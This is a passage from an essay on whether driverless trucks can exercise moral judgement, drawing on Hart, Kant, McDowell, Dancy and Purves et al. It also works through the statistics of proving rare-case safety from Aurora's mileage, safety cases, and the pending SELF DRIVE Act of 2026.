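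The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart traced a similar difficulty to the wording of rules. In a 1958 essay, he imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. General words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of debatable cases, a feature that Hart called open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied by imagining that local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but the rule was hardly meant for this one. Fuller concluded that even the core of a rule depends on the rule's purpose.

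Many American highways have signs that restrict the shoulder to emergency stopping. An engine fire is an emergency and a phone call is not, but a very sleepy driver is a less clear case. A driverless truck that pulls over because mud has covered one of its cameras is even harder to classify. Hart thought that lawmakers are handicapped in such cases because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't fully decided what they want. Somebody has to choose between keeping the shoulder clear and getting a truck that can't see properly out of traffic, because a dictionary definition of "emergency" won't settle the question. That choice makes the rule more definite.

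Hart still thought that rules work well for most cases, which fall within the core of a rule's meaning. But a human driver can leave borderline cases undecided until they matter, whereas a truck's software has to treat a muddy camera as either covered by a rule or not. Its engineers therefore decide in advance how the rule applies, whether or not they notice they are doing so.

### A rule for applying rules

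Immanuel Kant pointed out in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that people can't apply rules by relying on rules alone. If a second rule explained how to apply the first, they would need a third to apply the second, and so on. At some point a person must recognise that a case falls under a rule without another rule to help. Kant called this ability judgement, and thought people could improve it with practice but not learn it from instructions. A doctor or a judge may know all the rules of the profession and still misapply them.

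Suppose a carrier tells its drivers to fit chains when a road is icy. A new driver asks what "icy" means, and the carrier answers that a road is icy if frozen water makes it slippery. He asks how slippery it has to be. However many definitions the carrier adds, the driver will eventually have to check the road and decide for himself.

In a computer this regress ends. An ADS might class a road as icy when a network's output rises above 0.8, and its processor compares the two numbers without consulting a rule for comparing numbers. Kant's argument therefore doesn't prove that a machine can never apply a rule, but it shows that something other than a stated rule has to perform the last step, in a person or a machine, and that extra rules can't guarantee that the step is correct. If the network outputs 0.9 for wet tarmac, the processor compares the numbers correctly but the ADS still wrongly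 classes the road as icy.

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to count in twos. The pupil reaches 1,000, continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and sincerely believes he is carrying on as before. His teacher's examples all stopped short of 1,000, so they are consistent with what he does. Any correction from the teacher is another instruction that he could misunderstand.

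Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, apply Wittgenstein's ideas to machines. They treat moral rules as pieces of language that a computer can encode and process. They also claim that humans, like ordinary AI systems, satisfy the extended Church–Turing thesis, roughly the view that a standard computer can efficiently simulate any physical process of computation. If they are right, some program could do whatever a trucker does when he decides that the road is icy, but nobody has shown that the thesis is true of brains.

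### What a good driver notices

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell used the example of Wittgenstein's pupil to attack the idea that moral judgement can be codified. He argued that a kind person is sensitive to what situations require, and that this sensitivity is more like perception than the use of a formula. If someone tried to turn it into a set of rules, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which applying them mechanically would seem wrong (quoted in a 2015 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *Should we stop killer robots?*). McDowell thought people expect to find such rules because they assume that acting consistently means following a formula, whereas the example of the pupil suggests that even counting in twos doesn't rest on a formula alone.

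Suppose an experienced trucker teaches a novice to leave extra room for a cyclist in a side wind, for a horse, and for a car with a mattress tied to its roof. A week later the novice drops back from a car whose driver is arguing with a passenger. Nobody had mentioned arguments, and a written list would probably have covered only the trucker's three examples. McDowell would say that the novice has begun to see the road as his teacher sees it.

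McDowell's claim that any moral code will "inevitably" get some cases wrong is hard to prove. People who write moral codes keep running into such cases, but the failure of every code so far doesn't show that a better one must fail.

Jonathan Dancy took the idea further. He is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that good moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and later work, he argued that a fact may count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may not be a reason if you had stolen the book from a library.

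Suppose that when a truck approaches the woman waving beside the ditch, a car has already pulled over and a man has got out. That is normally a reason for the truck to drive on, because she now has help and another stopped vehicle would add to the danger. But if she is backing away from the man, his presence is a reason to stop. A planner that always lowers the value of stopping when somebody else has stopped would wrongly treat his presence as a reason to drive on.

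A critic could say that the example misdescribes the reason for driving on. The reason is that she has help, and a man who frightens her is not help. Dancy could answer that help can also be a reason not to drive on, for instance if the helper is drunk and is offering her a lift. The critic would then have to describe the reason even more carefully.

The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make the more damaging point that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another even if rules cover every case. A rule can include the conditions under which the change occurs. An engineer could program the planner to treat another stopped car as a reason not to stop unless the person looks afraid, and as a reason to stop if she does. To show that judgement can't be reduced to rules, Dancy must also show that no finite list of such conditions would be complete, and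 his examples don't establish that.

### Two arguments against machines

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied these arguments about human judgement to machines in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human in control. The paper contains two separate arguments. The first three lines below follow the summary in Philosophical Disquisitions, with "machine" in place of "autonomous weapon system".

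1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The other argument concerns motives.

4. Anyone who decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons.
5. A machine cannot act for the right reasons.
6. Therefore, there is a serious moral objection to letting a machine decide matters of life and death.

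The arguments about codifiability and motives are independent, so either could succeed if the other failed. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the argument about motives but explains that it is meant to hold even if machines make moral decisions as good as a human's. Someone who thinks a truck should not make the decision, however well it decides, therefore needs the argument about motives. The fear that a truck will do the wrong thing is closer to the argument about codifiability.

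Purves and his colleagues spend little time on the claim that a machine would need a set of rules, which seems obvious to them because computers run on step-by-step instructions. They cite McDowell, Dancy and others to show that moral judgement cannot be codified. They leave open whether judgement requires conscious experience, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and particular verdicts until they fit together. But they doubt that a programmed computer could have any of these, and cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce people's tacit knowledge.

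Purves and his colleagues intend these claims to apply to all future machines as well as present ones. Philosophical Disquisitions argues that this is far too confident, because the claims rest on uncertain views about minds and morality, and predictions about what AI can never do have often turned out wrong.

### Do good decisions share a pattern?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against particularism in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). Children learn words such as "unfair" from a limited number of examples and apply them to new cases in ways that other people mostly accept. Nobody could learn to do this if unfair acts had nothing in common except the word, so there must be a pattern in the acts themselves. By the same reasoning, the novice trucker could extend his lesson from the mattress to the argument only because the cases have something in common,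 perhaps that each vehicle or animal might suddenly need more room.

This is a strong argument against the idea that right decisions have nothing in common. It is a weaker argument for written rules, because people can recognise patterns they can't describe, such as a friend's face. Schieman (2022), who examines whether weapons could follow the law, quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". An engineer who asks truckers for their rules may learn only about the parts of their skill that they are aware of.

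McDowell could also reply that only someone with certain concerns can see the pattern. Funny remarks have little in common except that they amuse people with a certain sense of humour. If unkind acts are like that, a machine would have to learn a great deal about people before it could learn what is unkind. That would be hard for an ADS, though not obviously impossible.

Another defence of codifiability is that moral principles may be numerous and have different weights, yet still be finite. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), listed about seven basic duties, including duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs and avoid harming others. Some arithmetic shows how far this defence can go. Suppose that 20 kinds of fact can affect whether a truck should stop for the woman. If each fact always has the same weight, engineers need 20 numbers. If any two facts can also change each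 other's effect, as her fear changes the effect of the parked car, there are another 190 pairs and the total is 210. If every combination can have an effect of its own, the total is

2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575

All three totals are finite, so Dancy's changes of direction don't make a code impossible. But nobody could choose a million weights by hand, and adding a twenty-first kind of fact would double the number. The calculation also works only if engineers know all the relevant kinds of fact, and Aristotle and Hart doubted that anyone could. Ross didn't supply weights. He thought that when duties conflict, a person can only study the situation and form a considered opinion, so even his short list leaves the decision to judgement.

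The calculations may also take too long. *On the computational complexity of ethics* finds that most problems posed by moral theories have tractability issues, meaning roughly that the time or memory needed for an exact answer becomes unmanageable as the problem gets bigger. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that machines that infer their moral principles from examples can't reproduce human moral reasoning because of the halting problem. This is Alan Turing's discovery that no single program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever finish.

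Neither result gives a driver much advantage over a driverless truck. A trucker can't work through a million combinations either, and has to settle for a decent answer in the time available. The halting problem concerns a method that would work for every program, while a truck's planner only has to choose from the options it has found by a deadline, so it will always reach a decision, though perhaps a bad one.

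### Two meanings of "codifiable"

Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a programmer doesn't have to write moral principles. A machine could infer them from a large set of sample cases, or engineers might one day copy a human brain in silicon. The networks in today's trucks already learn much of their driving from recordings. If judgement can come from training, a machine may not need a set of rules, and the first premise of the argument looks false.

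A defender could reply that a trained network is still a code, because it is a finite set of numbers and instructions. But "codifiable" is ambiguous. It may mean that people can state good judgement as principles they can read and apply, or only that some finite program would reach the same decisions as a person with good judgement, even if nobody could understand how.

McDowell and Dancy give reasons to think that judgement can't be codified in readable principles. Purves and his colleagues also need the premise that a machine can exercise judgement only if judgement is codifiable. That premise is false if "codifiable" means expressible in readable principles, because a machine needs only a program that works. It is true if the word means expressible in any working program, but McDowell and Dancy's arguments don't show that judgement is uncodifiable in that sense. The argument is therefore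 convincing only if the word changes meaning partway through. Purves and his colleagues could repair it by showing that judgement requires consciousness and that no computer can be conscious, but then they would no longer need the claim about codifiability.

A trained truck may still lack judgement. A network that learns from ten thousand recordings of truckers driving past stranded motorists may learn to do the same, because the recordings show what truckers do rather than what they ought to do. Developers who put written limits on a network bring back Hart's problem, because the limits contain words such as "roadway" and "obstruction", or numbers that stand in for them.

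### The trucker who does not care

To support their argument about motives, Purves and his colleagues imagine a sociopath who joins an army that is defending its country. He kills only enemy soldiers and obeys the laws of war, because he likes following orders. He never sees the harm he does as a reason not to do it. According to *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which quotes the story in full, the group concludes that anyone who objects to using this soldier should also object to autonomous weapons.

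A trucker of the same type would keep to every speed limit and brake for children, but only because a crash would spoil his record. Licensing officials don't test motives, and most people would rather share a road with him than with a kind driver who is half asleep. But he has no reason to stop for the woman beside the ditch if nobody will find out that he drove past her. That is a worry about what he will do, and a machine that reliably stopped for her would not share the fault. Purves and his colleagues must mean that something is missing even when the trucker does stop.

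They think their argument applies less strongly to driverless cars, because cars exist for a peaceful purpose and only rarely have to make decisions that may kill somebody. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* objects that this comparison of numbers is hard to use without saying how many lethal decisions are acceptable. It also points out that city driving is full of unwritten rules, and asks whether a vehicle could decide that breaking the speed limit by 10% is appropriate.

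The claim that lethal decisions are rare is doubtful for trucks. A truck will almost never have to choose which of two people to kill, but each time it selects a speed in the rain, it creates a small risk of killing someone. If these choices count as life-and-death decisions, every trip involves many of them, and the objection applies to ordinary interstate driving. Otherwise, it hardly applies to trucks. Purves and his colleagues are willing to accept that the objection applies this broadly, since they think it plausible that no autonomous system could meet their standard.

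*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) compares machines with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. It argues that a machine is preferable on this point because it can't act for the wrong reasons, whereas a real soldier probably acts for the right ones but may not. Truckers sometimes act for bad reasons too, such as when they tailgate out of anger or drive on through fog because they are paid by the mile. Software has neither motive, but the people who build and run it have motives of their own. If a carrier's managers decide that its trucks should never lose time helping a stranger, their greed affects anyone who needs help at the roadside, even though there is no greedy driver in the truck.

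That suggests looking instead for the right reasons in the people who set a truck's priorities. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* similarly suggests that in armies it may be enough for commanders to have the right intentions when they give orders. Engineers can care about stranded motorists in general, but not about this particular woman, because they finished their work before she left the road. A well-designed truck can provide some of the help she may be owed. If she is also owed somebody's concern, only a person can provide that, perhaps a specialist at a remote desk.

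### A truck that stops when it is out of its depth

A truck may not need a driver's judgement if it can recognise the cases that call for it and stop. Burri (2017) offers a similar defence of autonomous weapons in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* According to a passage quoted in *A case for "killer robots"*, a weapon doesn't have to be a sophisticated moral thinker or replace soldiers in all circumstances, as long as a conscientious officer uses it only where it can identify sufficient conditions for a permissible attack.

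Engineers need only find sufficient conditions for a manoeuvre, which is much easier than defining every situation in which it is right. For example, a truck might be allowed to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down van in daylight, with a long view of an empty road and nobody standing near the van. If any of these conditions isn't met, the truck waits. Such a rule forbids many manoeuvres that a good driver would make, but it permits few bad ones. The ODD applies the same idea to a whole trip.

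This defence works better for weapons than for trucks. A weapon that doesn't fire may fail to protect somebody, but it doesn't injure anyone itself. A truck at 65 mph has no equivalent option, because it must steer or brake, and even pulling over can injure somebody, as it did in the Cruise crash.

A little algebra shows how much the instruction to stop when in doubt leaves open. Let p be the chance that the truck's plan is wrong, H the harm if it is, and S the harm to expect from stopping. Stopping is better if

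p > S/H

Suppose H is 10 units. Beside a wide, empty shoulder, S might be 0.5, so the truck should stop if there is more than a 5% chance that its plan is wrong. On a narrow bridge in fog, S might be 6, so the truck should stop only if that chance is above 60%. Engineers can program both thresholds, but somebody must first judge how dangerous it is to stop in each type of place.

The truck also needs an accurate estimate of p, the chance that it will make a mistake in an unfamiliar situation. If it estimates p at 2% when the true figure is 50%, it will drive on even where stopping is easy. To estimate p well, the truck must be able to tell whether its rules were made for the case in front of it. Kant called this ability judgement. Engineers can write further rules for telling which cases the original rules fit, but the truck will meet cases that nobody foresaw when writing those further rules.

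The woman beside the ditch may not put the truck in doubt at all, because the scene looks ordinary to its software.

Part of the defence still holds, because a truck does not need to be good at recognising its limits if it stops readily and stopping does little harm. People can choose roads where stopping is usually that safe, with wide shoulders, light traffic and a repair crew nearby. By choosing the road before the truck sets out, they supply the judgement it lacks. This is a reasonable case for driverless trucks on selected routes, but not for trucks that could replace a driver anywhere.

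### Incomplete rules, missing judgement and worse driving

Concluding that machines will drive worse than people because rules are incomplete requires two further premises. One is that a machine lacks judgement if its rules are incomplete, and the other is that a machine without judgement will drive worse than a person.

Aristotle and Hart make it hard to deny that any list of rules written in advance will be incomplete. This shows that machines lack judgement only if machines can do nothing but apply such a list. Some software can do nothing else, but a trained network may be able to do more, and a working copy of a human brain certainly could. Machines could also lack judgement for another reason, for instance if judgement requires consciousness.

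Even if machines lack judgement, they will behave worse than human drivers only if nothing else makes up for the lack and the drivers use the judgement they have. Philosophical Disquisitions separates three types of mistake that a machine or a person can make: getting the facts wrong, making the wrong moral decision, and carrying out a good decision badly. In its example, a soldier with sound moral judgement still selects the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine with no moral judgement does so only 5% of the time.

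The same can happen on the road. The table gives assumed numbers of mistakes in 1,000 difficult situations.

| Type of mistake | Human drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the facts wrong | 40 | 15 |
| Making the wrong moral decision | 5 | 30 |
| Carrying out the decision badly | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 55 |

Here the trucks make six times as many moral mistakes as the drivers but fewer mistakes overall. If each moral mistake does twice as much harm as any other, the weighted totals are 75 for the drivers and 85 for the trucks, so the drivers do less harm. Which of them behaves better therefore depends on how often each type of mistake happens and how much harm it does, and nobody can find those numbers by arguing about the nature of rules.

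## How could anyone show that driverless trucks handle rare cases well enough?

A driverless truck's driving record is the obvious place to look for its mistakes, and Aurora has the longest record on public highways. Its trucks passed 100,000 driverless miles in October 2025, according to Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) puts the total at more than 250,000 by January, with "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions". Chris Paxton's figure for June was 440,000, and at that pace the trucks would have passed 500,000 during the summer.

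These miles are easy to confuse with totals that include supervised driving. Aurora also reported more than 4.5 million commercial miles by the end of January, but a human driver supervised about 17 in every 18 of them. FMCSA's figure of more than 500,000 miles, from the trial of warning beacons, includes supervised driving too. Even on the "driverless" miles, there was usually an observer in the cab, who didn't drive but could have noticed smoke or a strange noise.

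Aurora also decides which collisions count as "attributed" to its system, and its letter doesn't give the number of other collisions. If a car ran into a truck parked on the shoulder, Aurora could leave that collision out, even if the truck had stopped in a bad place.

Federal crash reports are a better check, because manufacturers must file them regardless of who was at fault. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that NHTSA has required these reports for several years under Standing General Order 2021-01. OOIDA, the small truckers' association, complained of "mostly voluntary federal reporting requirements", according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025). That is misleading about crashes but fair about mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate and which the order doesn't require companies to report.

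### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose Aurora's claim is correct. If its trucks cause collisions at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is about

e^(−rn)

This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, which gives an upper limit of 3/n, as with the warning beacons. The limit is 12 collisions per million miles for 250,000 miles and about 7 for 440,000.

Fatal crashes are far rarer than that. Farrah (2026), head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, testified to a Senate committee in *Hit the Road, Mac* that 5,969 people died in American crashes involving large trucks in 2022. American trucks drive roughly 330 billion miles a year, so there is about one death for every 55 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless trucks are no deadlier, companies would need about 166 million miles without a death. If each truck drove 200,000 miles a year, a fleet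 of 25 would take 33 years, and a fleet of 200 would take about four.

Driverless trucks could also fail this test despite being safer than human drivers. If they killed people at half the rate human drivers do, they would have only a 22% chance of covering 166 million miles without a death.

Injury crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Farrah reports that 114,552 large trucks were in injury crashes in 2023, or about one for every 2.9 million miles. Companies would need nearly 9 million miles without such a crash to show that their trucks did no worse than that. A truck with an ordinary driver has about a 92% chance of completing 250,000 miles without one, so Aurora's record is roughly what we would expect from an average truck.

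The trucks also keep changing. Aurora says its February 2026 software was the fourth release since driverless service began in April 2025, and new hardware followed in July. Evidence from an old version applies to a new one only if the changes didn't make the driving worse. Waymo's school-bus violations began after a software release caused an existing feature to malfunction.

### Five successes out of five

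A truck's overall crash rate is a poor measure of how well it handles rare cases. If a truck meets a flagger whose gestures contradict the signs once every 50,000 miles, it will meet about five in 250,000 miles. A truck that mishandles 45% of these encounters would still have about a 5% chance of handling all five correctly (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so five successes out of five don't rule out a failure rate of nearly half.

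The table shows how many successes in a row would rule out lower failure rates.

| Cases, all handled well | Highest plausible failure rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 250,000 |
| 30 | 10% | 1.5 million |
| 300 | 1% | 15 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 million |

Even the five successes are doubtful if the company counts only collisions as failures. If one in 20 mishandled encounters with a flagger leads to a collision, a truck that mishandled all five encounters would still have a 77% chance of avoiding a collision.

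Rare cases also differ from one another. If there were 1,000 kinds, and a truck met each kind once in 5 million miles on average, it would meet about 50 cases in 250,000 miles, nearly all of different kinds. If it handled all 50, its average failure rate across all kinds would probably be below 6%. But it would not have met about 950 of the kinds, and it could fail every time at one of those. A fleet of 2,000 trucks driving 200,000 miles a year each would meet that kind about 80 times a year.

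Waymo's cars have a low average crash rate but have still failed in some rare cases. Farrah cites his association's finding that they had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 8.04 for human drivers. Over the 29.88 million miles Waymo drove there without a human driver, those rates amount to about 26 crashes instead of 240, which is far too large a difference to be chance. Yet Waymo's cars also drove past school buses in Austin and into a flood in San Antonio, and such failures are too rare to affect the average much.

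### The drivers they replace

A driverless truck doesn't have to be perfect to improve on someone who keeps driving through fog or falls asleep. Even a careful and competent driver, as the British standard requires, sometimes gets tired or misreads a road.

On human error, Farrah reports that 6.4% of drivers were looking at or using a handheld device in daylight in 2023, and that handling a phone makes a crash two to six times as likely. Farrah also reports that more than 55% of people injured or killed on the road tested positive for alcohol or another drug. But these figures cover many people besides truckers, who must take random drug and alcohol tests, and a positive result doesn't prove that the drug contributed to the crash.

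The gain from automation also depends on which drivers it replaces. Farrah cites an estimate by Chamber of Progress that replacing 1.3% of California's drivers with automated vehicles could have prevented 411 deaths between 2020 and 2022, while replacing 13% could have prevented 1,342. Replacing ten times as many drivers prevents only about 3.3 times as many deaths. The estimate therefore seems to assume that automation replaces the most dangerous drivers first, whereas driverless trucks replace licensed professionals.

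The best-known figures on why truckers crash come from the Large Truck Crash Causation Study, for which FMCSA and NHTSA investigated nearly 1,000 serious crashes from 2001 to 2003. Investigators recorded fatigue in about 13% of the trucks' drivers and found that about 23% of the trucks were going too fast for the conditions. If those shares still hold, and fatigue caused every crash in which investigators recorded it, driverless trucks would avoid about one crash in eight by eliminating driver fatigue. They could also avoid many of the crashes caused by excessive speed if they estimated grip and visibility correctly.

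These are shares of crashes, so they leave out the storms that drivers waited out and the wrecks they steered round. We can't use them to work out whether a trucker misjudges an icy bridge once in 100 crossings or once in 10,000. To show that they match the first rate, driverless trucks would need about 300 crossings without a mistake, and for the second, about 30,000. Many carriers already have cameras and brake recorders in their trucks, and could use them to count how often drivers slow down or park when road sensors report ice. That would give driverless trucks a definite target.

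### Dry days and easy roads

Land Line's *OOIDA tells regulators to pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle hype* (2025) quotes OOIDA's objection that research often presumes automated vehicles are safer because they may show advantages "under narrow and carefully controlled circumstances". For example, most of Aurora's first 250,000 miles came before the release that let its trucks drive in rain, and bad weather often constrained the trucks during Aurora's first year while human drivers kept working.

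Comparing a driverless fleet's crash rate with the average for human drivers can be misleading if the fleet avoids bad weather. If human-driven trucks have one crash per million miles on dry roads and three in bad weather, and drive a fifth of their miles in bad weather, their average is 1.4. A driverless fleet that runs only on dry days and has 1.2 crashes per million miles would look 14% safer, but its crash rate would be 20% higher than that of human drivers on the same days.

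The human average can also change without any driver getting worse. If driverless trucks take over much of the dry-day freight, so that two-fifths of human driving happens in bad weather, the human average rises to 1.8. A fair comparison therefore matches trips by road, weather, time of day and load. Companies would also have to count the trips they cancelled. Aurora reported 100% on-time performance in a year when weather often constrained its trucks, which is possible if loads it holds back never count as late.

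### Adding evidence without adding miles

Engineers can stage rare cases on a test track. In a few weeks, they could stage 300 encounters with a flagger giving contradictory directions, whereas trucks on the road would need about 15 million miles to have 300 such encounters. But if the flagger wears the same vest and stands in the same light every time, the runs amount to far fewer than 300 different cases. Likewise, Aurora's four million tests before its February release are strong evidence only if they covered many different situations.

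A simulator can vary the scene far more, but its results must be checked against real driving. Engineers can use it to predict how far a trailer will swing on a wet track, then drive the real truck and measure the swing. An outsider can also hold back recordings of 20 real failures and check whether the simulator reproduces them. If it reproduces all 20, it probably misses fewer than 14% of failures of that sort, but if it reproduces only 12, a simulated test without failures is weak evidence that the truck can handle such cases.

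Supervised driving also provides evidence. If contradictory flaggers appear once per 50,000 miles, Aurora's 4.5 million commercial miles would include about 90 of them. If the trucks handled all 90 without help, their failure rate would probably be below about 3%. When a human driver took over, engineers could simulate what the truck would have done. But the evidence would be weaker because the 90 cases would be spread over several years of changing software.

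Developers combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that a truck can drive from Dallas to Houston in rain with nobody aboard. Narrower claims support it, for example that the truck detects standing water, slows down enough and can leave the road if the water is too deep. Each claim needs evidence, such as measurements from a test track. Critics can challenge a specific part of the argument. In San Antonio, the weak part was the assumption that slowing down was enough for deep water.

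The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the company preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the danger. The independent adviser had not checked the work properly.

An auditor who only reads the document may make the same mistake. In a better audit, outsiders would choose test cases after the developer has finished the software, and they would see the failures as well as the successes. Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* quotes a driver named Wood, who compares self-certification by truck developers to the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX and wants independent tests that involve truckers. Truckers would be good at inventing test cases because they know which situations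 engineers are likely to overlook.

### Who would check a safety case?

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (HR 7390) would forbid manufacturers from selling an automated driving system without first developing a safety case for it. The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". It would describe the system's sensors and backups, the conditions it is designed to operate in (its ODD), the hazards that engineers analysed, and the criteria they used to decide that its performance was good enough.

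The manufacturer would also have to explain how the system recognises the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), obeys traffic law and responds to objects and events "likely to be present", such as emergency crews and school buses. Read literally, that last requirement leaves out the unlikely events that are hardest to test.

Manufacturers would have to give the safety case to the Department of Transportation only on request. In a letter to Congress dated 9 March, *Opposition to H.R. 7390, SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), OOIDA president Todd Spencer objected that nobody in government would have to verify the safety case, and that the department might never see it. He called this "self-certification" and pointed to the electronic devices that log truckers' hours, whose makers also certify their own products. Abbott (2026) reports in *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would allow autonomous manufacturers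 to self-certify* that FMCSA removes devices from its approved list almost every month.

American carmakers already certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. This works reasonably well because most standards specify a test, and regulators can buy a car and repeat it. No comparable test exists for "unreasonable risk", so OOIDA's objection is stronger here than it would be for seat belts. But manufacturers would have reasons to be honest, because the department could demand a safety case at any time and penalise violations, and injured people could still sue.

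Companies would have to report their mileage every quarter, so Spencer was wrong to claim that they would have to report only after a crash. The mileage requirement would end five years after the department issued the rule. These reports would supply the mileage missing from today's crash reports, but not the breakdown by road and weather that a fair comparison needs.

The bill's definition of a reportable crash has another gap, because it covers only crashes in which the automated driving system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. If a truck pulls over in fog, shuts its system down and is hit by a car ten minutes later, the company might not have to report the crash. The definition also excludes near misses.

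Industry groups made their case before OOIDA sent its letter, so they weren't replying to it. Farrah argued that automated vehicles remove human error and cited 145 million miles of automated driving by his association's members, which include robotaxi companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) supported a draft of the bill partly because it would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Neither argument is a reason to keep an outsider from verifying a safety case. A supporter could reply that making the trucks wait for approval would lead to more deaths if they are already safer than human drivers, but the safety case is supposed to establish that they are safer.

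The BUILD America 250 Act, the highway bill that would make manufacturers responsible for a driver's duties, would set a clearer test. Peters and colleagues explain that manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that a driverless truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one, under a standard the department would write within two years. Regulators would still have to choose which human drivers to compare the truck with, and on which roads.

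Neither bill is law. The SELF DRIVE Act passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026, and FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists that vote as the bill's last action. In June the full committee still had no bipartisan agreement on the bill, though committee leaders hoped to add it to the final highway package. According to Land Line, both bills will lapse if they have not passed by the time the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Two earlier versions of the SELF DRIVE Act, from 2017 and 2021, failed to become law.
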